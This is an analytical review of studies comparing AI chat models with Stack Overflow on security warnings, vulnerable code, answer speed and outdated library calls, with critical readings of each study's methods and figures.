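Programmers often ask about one fault in their code without realising that it has a more serious one. Sajadi and colleagues describe a Stack Overflow user who had a text file with one web address per line. The user's Python program fetched each page and saved its address to another file, but the saved addresses ended in an unwanted `%0A`. The program fetched each page with this call:

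`requests.get(a, timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)`

The `%0A` is an encoded line break. Each line in the file ends with one, and the program passed it on as part of the address. Replacing `a` with `a.strip()` removes the line break and solves the user's problem.

The same line contains `verify=False`, which stops the program from checking the website's certificate. The connection is still encrypted, but the program no longer confirms who is at the other end. An attacker who controls the network, for example on public Wi-Fi, could pose as the website and read or change the data sent in either direction. Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 all explained the line break and suggested `strip()`, but none mentioned `verify=False`.

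A grader who checked only whether these answers solved the stated problem would mark them correct and relevant. The user's program would work but still have the same vulnerability, and the user might trust it more.

To measure how common this is, Sajadi and colleagues looked for Python and JavaScript questions that didn't mention security but contained insecure code. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, flagged 4,935 questions posted between 2015 and 2024. They built two sets of 150 questions. In the first, someone on Stack Overflow had pointed out a security problem in an answer or comment, and in the second, nobody had. The researchers also renamed variables and made other changes to the code in the second set, leaving the weakness in place, so that the models would be less likely to recognise the code from their training data.

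They gave each question to the three models without asking about security and read all 900 replies. The models warned about the weakness in these shares of cases:

| Set of questions | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on Stack Overflow had warned | 28% | 22% | 40% |
| Nobody had warned, and the code was altered | 13% | 12% | 17% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 12.6% to 40%, but Claude 3's lowest result was 18 of 150, or 12%.)

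Asking several models would have helped only a little. The published overlaps imply that at least one of the three models gave a warning on 71 questions in the first set and 34 in the second, so a programmer who asked all three every question would still have received no warning on 195 of the 300.

Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first set because their training data included the human warnings. That may be part of the reason, but the two sets differ in other ways. People are more likely to comment on an obvious weakness, so the first set probably contains easier cases. The second has a wider variety of weaknesses, and its altered code reads less naturally. A fairer test of memorization would use the same questions with and without the alterations.

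### Which weaknesses the models noticed

The models were more likely to notice some types of weakness than others. The researchers classified them by CWE, the public catalogue of software weaknesses. These are the results for some of the types the models noticed most often, with both sets combined:

| Weakness | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information written to a log file (CWE-532) | 29% | 20% | 46% |
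| Password or other credentials written into the code (CWE-798) | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Sensitive information stored unencrypted (CWE-312) | 26% | 16% | 37% |
| Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser (CWE-79) | 20% | 16% | 38% |

Even for these types, each model warned in fewer than half of the cases. Across the three models, only 11% of replies mentioned code that lets an attacker use up a system's resources (CWE-400). Path traversal (CWE-22), in which an attacker manipulates a file name to reach restricted files, got at most one warning. The difference might be because a password is visible in the code, whereas to spot path traversal a reader has to work out where a file name comes from and what an attacker could put in it. However, some of the rarer types appeared in only a few questions.

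Warnings about credentials in the code were about equally common in the two sets (30% and 29%). For log files, warnings fell from 32 of 87 replies to 1 of 18. Those 18 replies cover only six questions, but the contrast suggests that altering the code, or the absence of a human warning, affected some types more than others.

The study included no secure code, so it can't measure how often the models would raise false alarms. A model that ended every answer with a list of possible dangers would have done very well. CodeQL also makes mistakes, and some of the code it flagged may have been harmless where it was used, such as in a short script that one person runs at home.

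### How the warnings compare with human ones

When the models did warn about a weakness, they usually explained more than people had. GPT-4 and Llama 3 each gave the cause in 95% of their warnings and Claude 3 in 91%, compared with 82% for people. The models were also more likely to describe how an attacker could exploit the weakness and how to fix it. Llama 3 offered a fix in 88% of its warnings in the first set. People and models all described attacks less often than causes and fixes, but GPT-4 described them more often than the other two models.

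This comparison favors the models somewhat, because it covers 150 human warnings but only the 33 to 60 cases in the same set that each model noticed, which were probably easier to explain. Many of the human warnings were also short comments rather than full answers. One told the asker to read about SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, and the standard defence against it. That may be enough for an experienced programmer, but a beginner would probably learn more from GPT-4's response, which included corrected code.

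The study can't show whether people or models warn more often, because the researchers chose only questions with a human warning for the first set and only questions without one for the second. People warned on at least 150 of the 4,935 questions, or about 3%. The true rate was probably higher, since the first set contains exactly 75 Python and 75 JavaScript questions, which suggests that the researchers stopped when they had enough. It could still be lower than GPT-4's.

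ChatGPT sometimes raises security without being asked. Before the main study, Sajadi and colleagues searched 3,794 conversations that developers had shared publicly by October 2023. They found 102 technical conversations that mentioned security, and ChatGPT had brought it up first in 69 of them. Most of its remarks were general, such as a reminder to protect users' privacy, and only about a third applied to the user's own code. Users followed up on the subject in 14 of the 69 conversations. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a database query after it mentioned SQL injection, which shows that an unrequested warning can change what a programmer does.

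### Asking for security

A programmer can also ask the model to look for security problems. Sajadi and colleagues took 50 questions on which none of the models had warned, 25 from each set, and added "Address security vulnerabilities" to the end of each. GPT-4 then warned on 19 of the 25 questions from the first set but only 6 of the 25 from the second.

The researchers then added CodeQL's description of the weakness instead, and GPT-4 addressed the weakness in its answers to 24 questions from the first set and 20 from the second.

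| What GPT-4 received | Warnings, first set | Warnings, second set |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| The question and a request to address security | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| The question and CodeQL's findings | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The first row shows zeros because the researchers picked questions that had produced no warning. The improvement in the first set is still large, which suggests that GPT-4 could often recognise a weakness but did not do so when the question was about something else. In the second set, it mostly failed to find the weakness even when asked to look. CodeQL's output helped there because it identified the weakness, so the last row measures how well GPT-4 relayed CodeQL's findings rather than its own ability to find weaknesses.

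Adding CodeQL's findings led GPT-4 to neglect the user's actual question in 4 of the 50 cases. One user wanted to stop a program from creating several database entries for the same person, but received advice only about logging and passwords. The researchers built a small tool that runs CodeQL on the code in a question and adds the results automatically. This seems sensible, because the programmers who most need the warning are the least likely to think of asking for it.

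### Tests of newer models

Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to designing secure systems. The models did well at recalling facts and recognising known weaknesses, but much worse at judging a whole design or creating one. The researchers also found 51 recurring misconceptions about software security in the models' answers. Most of the models were small or older, so the results probably understate what the best models of the time could do.

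In one recent test on infrastructure code, the scripts that set up servers and networks, ChatGPT and Gemini still did not reliably warn about insecure code they had written themselves. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026), ChatGPT wrote insecure code with a warning in 17% of cases and without one in 44%. For Gemini, the figures were 37% and 34%.

Two studies from June 2026 tested stronger models on security questions from ordinary users. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 270 requests for advice from a public collection of conversations with chat models. Five models each answered every request ten times, and model judges scored the replies from 1 to 10 against a checklist. The table shows how many of the 270 requests averaged at least 7, a score the researchers describe as good but improvable.

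| Model | Requests with an average score of 7 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% |

The results for the top three models are impressive, but the scoring may have favored them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each rated their own answers highest. The researchers therefore averaged the scores given by GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude. This reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but Qwen and Llama had no chance to score their own answers. Models by OpenAI and Anthropic also drafted the checklists, which two researchers then revised. An answer lost no points for omitting a danger that both the models and the researchers had overlooked.

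Some high-scoring answers also contradicted each other. The researchers asked Claude whether HTTPS makes a site safe and got two answers that both scored at least 9. One correctly explained that HTTPS provides encryption and confirms the domain. The other said that it guarantees only encryption, leaving out the domain check that `verify=False` turns off. Consistency doesn't prove quality either, since Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but had the lowest scores.

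*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions rewritten from Reddit, on subjects such as scams, stalking and lost accounts. The models averaged 82%, and GPT-5 scored highest at 87%. Each model answered every question five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers using a scheme written for each question by experts with more than ten years' experience, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' own.

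An 82% on this test is less impressive than it sounds, because a reply also earns points for avoiding harmful statements. For one question about Tor, a network that hides its users' identity, the factual part of the scoring scheme has 13 points for things an answer should include and 8 for things it should avoid. An empty reply would get 8 of the 21 points, or 38%.

The low scores probably matter more than the average. Overall, 14% of replies scored below 65%, and that share ranged from 7% for GPT-5 to 36% for Qwen 3. Newer versions were not reliably better. Grok 4.20 scored three points lower than Grok 4, and Qwen improved by 16 points, but most other changes between versions were small.

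Some of the worst replies failed to mention a danger the user had not raised. When a user asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that an abusive partner might notice the removal and turn violent. On a question about moving a file into an encrypted vault, the models averaged only 53%, because they did not point out that copying the file leaves the original where it was. These users weren't asking about code, but the failure resembles the one over `verify=False`. Neither June study tested whether a current model would notice that line in a question about something else. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4 did, but the spyware replies are a reason not to assume so.

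Neither study compared the models with people. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that their experts rarely relied on advice on Reddit when writing the marking schemes, because it was of limited use and accuracy. This suggests that human answers would also have scored well below full marks, but the experts did not measure the quality of the advice, and it came from Reddit users rather than Stack Overflow users.

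## Insecure code in the answers

Models often fail to warn about security weaknesses in code that users give them. Their answers can also introduce new weaknesses, which programmers may copy along with the code. Stack Overflow answers had this problem long before ChatGPT existed, so a fair judgement of a model's code depends partly on how secure the code in human answers is.

### How much of Stack Overflow's security code is insecure

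Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers posted between 2008 and 2017. All contained Java code for security tasks, such as encrypting data or setting up a secure connection. They checked the code by hand against a list of known mistakes and called an answer insecure if any of the code they labelled contained one. By this rule, 644 answers (45%) were insecure.

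Answers about SSL/TLS, the protocols behind HTTPS, were insecure most often, with 355 of 505 (70%) insecure. A common fix for a connection error was to accept every certificate, which has the same effect as the `verify=False` setting discussed earlier. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers had 32 copies of such code, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, and readers had commented on the danger under six others. The remaining 25 had no warning.

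Askers had accepted insecure answers about as often as secure ones (37% and 38%), so 45% of the accepted answers were insecure, the same as in the whole sample. This is a problem for any study that uses the accepted answer as its reference answer for a security question.

Votes were a poor guide to whether an answer was secure. A test that compares the rankings of the scores rather than their averages found no difference between secure and insecure answers (p = 0.97). Insecure answers had a higher average score (14, against 5 for secure ones), probably because a small number of them were very popular. Reputation may have been a slightly better guide. Among answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure.

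To keep the work manageable, Chen and colleagues looked only at code that appeared on Stack Overflow at least twice in similar form. Insecure code was repeated more often, so the 45% doesn't apply to the whole site, or even to all its security code. Of the 953 groups of similar code, 326 (34%) were entirely insecure and another 40 were mixed.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, found a lower rate of insecure code for Android. They labelled 1,360 distinct pieces of security-related code from answers and judged 31% insecure. Their rules were more lenient in places. For example, they accepted SHA-1, an ageing algorithm that Chen and colleagues counted as insecure for some uses.

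These figures are old, and people have edited many answers since. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. In C and C++, for instance, the share of vulnerable code had risen. But the results of two studies of Java cryptography held, including the one by Fischer and colleagues. Jallow and Bugiel did not repeat Chen and colleagues' study, but its results may well have held too, because it covers similar code.

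### From Stack Overflow into Android apps

To see whether insecure answers get used, Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code matching security-related snippets on Stack Overflow. They trained a program on their hand-labelled examples to classify all the snippets as secure or insecure. In its best test run, it missed 19 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones as insecure.

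Matching code appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. A single snippet, which accepts any certificate, appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 affected apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps examined.

Only 40,786 apps (3.1%) matched code from any answer, so that snippet must have appeared in a question, where people usually post code they already have. Some app developers may have copied it from there, but others could have got it from the same tutorial or library as the person asking. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third source could have supplied both Stack Overflow and the apps, but they consider copying from Stack Overflow more likely, partly because snippets with more views turned up in more apps.

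The study is good evidence that insecure code like that found on Stack Overflow was widespread in real apps, but much weaker evidence that the code came from Stack Overflow answers.

### When developers could use only one source

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that tested the effect of a source more directly. The 54 participants were Android developers, most of them students. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Google's official documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth group could use any of these or anything else on the web.

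Everyone had the same four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One was to store a user's login details on the phone, and another was to switch a connection to HTTPS despite a certificate error. The researchers did not mention security in their introduction. They checked beforehand that each source contained a secure solution to every task, then graded the security of the solutions that worked.

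| Source allowed | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |

Solutions from the Stack Overflow group were significantly less likely to be secure than those from the documentation or book groups. The Stack Overflow and documentation groups produced the same number of solutions that worked and were secure. But the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked and were insecure, compared with 3 in the documentation group, whose members more often failed to finish.

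Participants who could choose their own sources read more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow. But as time ran out, they often pasted in code from the site, which may be why their results were more like the Stack Overflow group's. According to the abstract of the original 2016 paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, participants visited 139 Stack Overflow threads, of which only 25% helped with the task and 17% contained secure code.

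A secure answer was therefore available but hard to find among the others. Because ChatGPT writes a single reply, users don't have to search, but their security depends more on what the model writes by default.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow code under the same scanner

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared ChatGPT and Stack Overflow directly. They gave the questions behind Chen and colleagues' answers to a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They then ran CodeQL, the static analysis tool that Sajadi and colleagues also used, on 108 pieces of Java code from each source.

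| CodeQL's findings | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 248 | 302 |
| Code samples with at least one | 87 of 108 (81%) | 83 of 108 (77%) |
| Types of weakness (CWEs) | 19 | 22 |

ChatGPT's code had 54 (18%) fewer vulnerabilities than the code from Stack Overflow. (The paper gives 20%, and its conclusion mistakenly states that ChatGPT had more.) But slightly more of ChatGPT's samples had at least one vulnerability, so a programmer who copied a single sample was about equally likely to get vulnerable code from either source.

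Even the 18% difference could be due to chance. Hamer and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the totals (p = 0.02), but their test treats all 550 findings as independent. They were not independent, because flaws cluster in certain samples, including one from Stack Overflow that contained 24. Comparing each ChatGPT sample with its human counterpart avoids this problem, and that comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.25).

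Of the 25 types of weakness found, one source had 19 and the other had 22, so they shared 16. Counting each type only once per sample, Hamer and colleagues found 274 distinct flaws, but only 25% of these appeared in both the ChatGPT and the Stack Overflow answers to the same question. A programmer who knew what to look for could therefore have benefited from checking the other source.

Some types differed more than the totals.

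| Type of weakness | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or weak cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327, CWE-328) | 95 | 122 |
| File or connection not closed properly (CWE-404, CWE-772) | 37 | 29 |
| Password or key written into the code (CWE-798) | 36 | 20 |
| Random number generator used wrongly (CWE-335) | 0 | 16 |
| Loop that can never end (CWE-835) | 8 | 0 |

The differences in the last three rows are statistically significant, though the same problem with clustered flaws applies. The researchers made 25 such comparisons, of which one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. The result for passwords and keys is the most plausible because the prompt encouraged ChatGPT to write them into the code. It required code that compiles, and a program that encrypts something needs a key.

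The results also cover only unusually complete human answers, because CodeQL can normally analyse Java only if it compiles, and most code on Stack Overflow is a fragment. Of the 3,739 pieces of Java code the researchers collected from human answers, only 216 compiled, and they excluded half of those because they had no ChatGPT version that compiled. All the answers were to security questions, where flaws are more likely than in ordinary programming.

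### What static analysis misses and wrongly flags

CodeQL turns a program into a database and searches it for patterns that usually indicate a fault. Hamer and colleagues ran 234 of these searches. The method is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can find only faults that somebody has written a search for.

It also knows little about what the code is for. Take this line, which selects MD5, an old hash function that turns any input into a short fingerprint:

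`MessageDigest.getInstance("MD5")`

A scanner may flag a line that uses MD5 wherever it appears. The warning is right if the program uses MD5 to protect passwords, because an attacker who steals the hashes can test guesses very quickly. It is a false alarm if the program only uses MD5 to find duplicate photos.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a web shop fetches an invoice like this:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))`

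The question mark keeps the user's input separate from the database command, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. But if nothing else in the program checks who owns the invoice, any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number. A scanner that searches for insecure patterns is likely to miss this flaw because no single line is wrong. Egli and Balebako (2026) make the general point in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* that static analysis does not account for context or how a program behaves when it runs.

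Counting findings also gives trivial and serious faults the same weight. Hamer and colleagues used CodeQL queries that check code quality as well as security, so their "vulnerabilities" include code that never runs and comparisons that are always true. This probably helps explain why CodeQL flagged 77% of the human samples, although Chen and colleagues had judged most of the answers in the same collection secure.

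These errors matter more because they probably don't affect both sources equally. The scanner has more to flag in a complete program than in a fragment that leaves the reader to write the dangerous part.

### Newer models and older answers

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, tested newer models on 31 programming tasks, nearly all related to security. The study used 117 code samples from Stack Overflow and 411 from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. ChatGPT was not one of the models, and two of the nine contributed only five samples in total.

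Rashidi used a simpler method than CodeQL. A program searched the text of each sample for patterns that suggest good or bad practice and calculated a score:

score = (secure patterns found / secure patterns sought) − (insecure patterns found / insecure patterns sought)

The result lies between −1 and 1. For storing passwords, the three secure patterns were a strong hash function designed for passwords, a random "salt" that gives identical passwords different hashes, and a safe way of comparing hashes. The one insecure pattern was a weak hash such as MD5. Code with a strong hash and a salt but no safe comparison would score 2/3 − 0/1 = 0.67. Code with MD5 and none of the secure patterns would score −1.

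The models averaged 0.40 and the Stack Overflow answers 0.12. The individual patterns give a more mixed picture.

| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Secure: strong password hashing | 1 of 6 (17%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Secure: checks whether a login token has expired | 6 of 20 (30%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |
| Insecure: builds a database command from raw user input | 2 of 16 (12%) | 0 of 52 (0%) |
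| Insecure: lets any website use the program's interface | 6 of 24 (25%) | 13 of 41 (32%) |
| Insecure: passes a command to the system shell in a risky way | 1 of 7 (14%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Insecure: secret for a login service written into the code | 0 of 20 (0%) | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| Insecure: key that protects user sessions written into the code | 0 of 4 (0%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

(Rashidi's text states that people allowed access from any website more often than the models did. According to the paper's own table, that was true only in Python.)

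There are few human samples, but the differences in password hashing and login secrets are too large to be plausibly due to chance. A bigger concern is that the two sources covered different tasks. Ten tasks had no human samples, so almost a third of the model samples had nothing to be compared with. This mismatch doesn't explain the gap. When the models' results are weighted to match the mix of tasks in the human sample, their average is about 0.43.

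Under the same reweighting, the models' code contained about 60% of the secure patterns looked for, compared with 21% for the human code. It also contained more of the insecure patterns, about 17% compared with 10%. The models still scored higher because their additional secure patterns outweighed the additional insecure ones.

Length probably accounts for part of both differences. The average model sample had 50 lines of code, and the average human one had 14. Rashidi asked the models for complete solutions, while people on Stack Overflow were answering specific questions and could leave the rest of the program to the asker. At least four of the six human answers on password storage contained neither a strong hash nor a weak one. They count as lacking a strong hash, but they aren't necessarily insecure advice, because they may have been about something else.

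The age of the human answers is another likely reason. Rashidi accepted any human answer with a positive score, including some written before today's recommendations, while the models had also learned from newer material. The comparison is therefore less fair to the people who wrote the answers, but it is relevant to a programmer who finds them today.

The patterns are weak evidence of whether any one sample is secure. Code can call a strong hash function and then store the original password next to the result. A secret written into the code is not always a flaw, because it is often a placeholder such as "your-client-secret". A login service would reject that text, so the programmer has to replace it, though many might put the real secret in the same place. A placeholder for a session key is more dangerous, because the program still runs with it. If nobody changes it, an attacker who guesses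 the text may be able to forge another user's session.

Rashidi and Hamer et al. used different models and methods, but both found more secrets and keys in model code than in human code. That agreement makes this the most convincing difference between the two sources, even though the exact percentages are uncertain. Before using a model's code, a programmer can fix the problem by checking for passwords and keys and moving any they find to a separate, protected setting.

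Models can often repair insecure code when asked. Rashidi gave models 21 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and scored 131 attempted repairs. In 77% of them, the model replaced the insecure pattern with the right defence. In another 16%, it removed the pattern without adding the defence. A scanner that searched only for the old pattern would pass this code. The models did best where a standard replacement exists, as with SQL injection, and worst where the repair needed an extra check, such as whether a file name leads outside the permitted folder.

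### Experiments with AI assistants

Code samples show what a model writes, but developers may correct the code, ignore it or make it worse. So researchers have also given developers an AI assistant and graded the programs they wrote.

Early experiments on whether AI assistants make code less secure had mixed results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them, all with models or tools older than today's. Perry and colleagues studied 47 students and professionals and found that access to an assistant led to less secure code. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Asare and colleagues studied 25 participants and found that solutions written with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were more secure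 on a harder task but no different in security on an easier one.

Jost and colleagues ran their own, larger experiment, hiring freelance developers to write part of a web application in Python, including registration and login, and telling them to pay attention to security. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. All three groups could also use any other source. After excluding 30 people who had not followed the rules about AI, the researchers had 53 in each group.

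Two researchers reviewed every program by hand and used two scanners to check for anything they had missed. This avoids some of the problems of relying on a scanner alone. A program could earn one point for storing passwords securely and one for each of four common vulnerabilities it avoided.

| Group | Working programs | Average security score of working programs (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 of 53 | 1.81 |
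| Free Gemini | 41 of 53 | 2.07 |
| Paid Gemini | 50 of 53 | 2.26 |

The differences in security were not statistically significant, although the difference between the group using paid Gemini and the group without AI came close (p = 0.065). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. There was no sign that Gemini made the code less secure, but even the best group earned fewer than half of the available points.

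Gemini users had their largest advantage over the others on password storage, where their rate of insecure solutions was about 22 percentage points lower. On two of the other vulnerabilities, the rates were almost the same. This fits Rashidi's finding that models are good at defences with a well-known standard solution. More experienced programmers also wrote somewhat more secure code, and several participants said they used their own knowledge to check Gemini's suggestions.

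The group without AI could use documentation and tutorials as well as Stack Overflow, and Gemini users could still visit Stack Overflow, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with Stack Overflow alone. Of the 159 participants, 84 reported using the site. Liu and colleagues restricted students to either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow, but they graded whether the programs worked, not whether they were secure. No published experiment appears to have both restricted participants in this way and graded security, which would be the most direct test of which source leads to safer software.

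Egli and Balebako argue that researchers comparing human and model code should give people and models the same instructions, and should test whether the code works before judging its security. Neither Hamer and colleagues nor Rashidi gave people and models the same instructions, because the human answers already existed. Egli and Balebako also describe a study in which one person wrote all the human code, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

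None of these comparisons covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. The commonly quoted figure that about 40% of AI-generated code is vulnerable comes from a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, who examined 1,689 programs for vulnerabilities related to a list of especially dangerous weaknesses. Current models probably do better on the same tasks, but we can't infer from the 40% figure how much better they do, or how often their answers to ordinary programming questions contain a security flaw.

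## How quickly answers arrive and how soon they go out of date

ChatGPT replies far sooner than a person does, but a fast answer is little help if it is out of date. Software keeps changing, so an answer that was once correct and secure may be wrong or insecure for a later version.

### How long people wait

A chat model usually replies within seconds. Xu and colleagues say an acceptable answer on Stack Overflow takes more than 13 days on average, but they mention the figure in passing and don't explain how they calculated it. *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021) reports much shorter times for about 9,500 questions on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), posted up to March 2020. The median time was 16 minutes to a first answer and 25 minutes to an accepted answer.

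Both figures can be right, because a few very long waits greatly raise the mean but hardly affect the median. If five people get answers after 10 minutes, 15 minutes, 25 minutes, 2 hours and 65 days, the median is the middle value, 25 minutes. The mean is about 13 days, although four of the five waited two hours or less.

*Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (2022) measures waiting time until the asker marks an answer as accepted, which can be long after the answer appeared. Someone who gets a working solution in 20 minutes but accepts it a month later is recorded as having waited a month. If the 13-day figure uses the same definition, it overstates how long people waited for help.

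Neither figure includes questions that nobody answered. Da Silva and colleagues counted 674,425 questions from the five months before ChatGPT's release. At the end of that period, 37% had no answer and 68% had no accepted answer. Some were only days old and may have been answered later, but a programmer who posts a question runs a real risk of getting no answer.

These waiting times also come from years when Stack Overflow was far busier, so they are a poor guide to how long someone posting today would wait. A programmer with a common problem doesn't need to post, because a search of the site will probably turn up an existing answer. A model's speed advantage is therefore largest for problems that nobody has written up before, which are also the problems where it has the least to draw on.

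### More errors on newer questions

Kabir and colleagues found errors in 47% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions from before ChatGPT's release and in 58% of its answers to later ones. The difference is statistically significant, but with about 250 questions in each group, the true gap could be from about 2 to 20 percentage points.

They suggest that the model did better on older questions because its training data had more information about them. GPT-3.5 may have lacked facts about software that changed after its September 2021 cutoff, or it may have remembered accepted answers to some of the older questions. The same two explanations are possible for the results on the newer questions in StackUnseen.

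Another result from the study is evidence against memory as the main explanation. GPT-3.5's answers were fully consistent with the accepted answer 22% of the time for both older and newer questions. If the model had been reproducing accepted answers to the older questions, that rate should have been higher for them. This test is rough, though, because an answer could lose its "consistent" label just by offering an extra solution.

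The split between old and new questions is also in the wrong place for measuring the effect of the training cutoff. The researchers put it at 30 November 2022, so questions from the previous 14 months count as old even though GPT-3.5's training data contained nothing about them. This probably makes the gap between the two groups look smaller than a split at the cutoff would.

Other differences between the groups may have widened the gap. Users have had more time to edit and clarify older questions, which would make them easier for a model to understand. People may also have begun to take their easier questions to ChatGPT, leaving harder ones for Stack Overflow. Later research shows that this shift did happen, but the newer questions in this sample date from roughly the first four months after ChatGPT's release, when the shift had only begun. The training cutoff is still the most likely main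 cause, but the study can't show how much of the 11-point gap it explains.

Even a single wrong answer can be hard to attribute to the cutoff. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrongly described `jaxb-impl`, a Java library that converts between XML files and Java objects, as no longer in development.

The `jaxb-impl` claim may never have been true, even though it looks outdated. Java's developers removed the JAXB tools from the Java Development Kit in 2018, and people have maintained them separately since. A model could easily confuse the two events. A later training cutoff would not necessarily correct this mistake, because the evidence against it was probably already in the training data.

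### Code for the wrong version

Programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. When the maintainers want to replace a function, they usually mark it as deprecated first, meaning it still works but people should stop using it. They may remove it in a later version. Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables of data, deprecated and later removed `df.append(row)`, a common way to add a row to a table.

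| Version of pandas | Released | What `df.append(row)` does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | July 2021 | Adds the row |
| 1.4 | January 2022 | Adds the row and prints a warning |
| 2.0 | April 2023 | Stops with an error |

GPT-3.5's training data ended between the first two releases, so it could not have covered the change. The model's advice to use `df.append` would still have worked for anyone with version 1.3. Whether such an answer is right depends on the version the user has installed, which many people don't mention when they ask. In this case, the replacement, `pd.concat`, is a safe answer because it works in all three versions.

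A newer model's training data would cover the removal of `df.append`, but it would also include years of older code and answers that use it. A later cutoff therefore makes outdated calls less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The error counts for GPT-3.5 give only a loose upper limit on how often it used outdated functions. Kabir and colleagues classed 39% of the code errors they found as wrong use of a library, function or programming interface. That category includes functions that no longer exist, functions ChatGPT invented and real functions it used incorrectly.

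Each case can look much the same to the user, since the program stops with an error indicating that the function doesn't exist. A deprecated call is harder to notice because it still runs, and the user may ignore the warning until an update breaks the program.

### Outdated answers on Stack Overflow

Human answers go out of date in the same way, but readers can point this out in comments. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, describe an answer that used a function called `.getToken()`. A reader commented that the function was deprecated, but nobody revised the answer for years. They cite earlier research that found nearly a third of comments calling for an improvement led to no change. Stack Overflow also hides some comments by default, so a visitor can miss the warning.

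Revisions in response to comments seem fairly rare. Bappon and colleagues collected 246,541 answers about Python, Java, C# and JavaScript, and only 27,552 of them (11%) had at least one comment and at least one edit. Some of those edits would have been unrelated to the comments. The true share could be a little higher if people deleted comments once the author had dealt with them. The other 89% are not necessarily out of date, since many answers have never needed a change, and the researchers did not estimate how many have needed one.

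The researchers built a browser extension, AUTOCOMBAT, that revises an answer using its comments. It sends the question, the answer and the comments to DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025. The model picks out the comments that request an improvement and makes only those changes. It is instructed to make a requested change even if the change looks technically wrong. This keeps the model from making changes that nobody requested, but a mistaken comment can spoil a good answer.

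To choose a model, the researchers tested four on 790 answers. GPT-5 recognised at least 96% of the cases in which the comments called for an improvement. But when the comments didn't call for one, it wrongly reported that they did in 36% of cases for answers with one comment and 67% for answers with six or more. DeepSeek missed more of the real cases but raised fewer false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unreliable, because the number of answers with a useful comment should be the same for every model, yet for answers with four or five comments, the published percentages imply 114 for DeepSeek and 132 for GPT-5.

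They then compared DeepSeek's revisions with the ones people had made. About 88% pursued the same technical goal as the human revision, 11% changed part of it and 1% lost it. These figures don't show that the revised code worked, because the graders judged only the goal. The test also left out comments that nobody had acted on, which are the ones the tool is meant for. Those comments may be harder to address, since people had presumably acted on the simplest ones first.

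The extension can't help with an outdated answer unless a reader has tried the code, seen it fail and reported it.

### Giving a model current information

A change to a library doesn't need to be in a model's training data if a web search or the library's documentation supplies the information when the model answers. In the pandas example, one line from the release notes would be enough.

Tests in which researchers gave models the relevant information are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence of how well search would work. In the security experiment by Sajadi and colleagues, GPT-4 found few of the harder weaknesses by itself but dealt with most of them when given a scanner's report. DeepSeek's revisions suggest that a model from 2025 can also use such information, because it usually made the right kind of change after receiving comments on what was wrong with each answer. A search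 has to find the relevant information first, and may return a tutorial for the wrong version or an old Stack Overflow answer that nobody has corrected.

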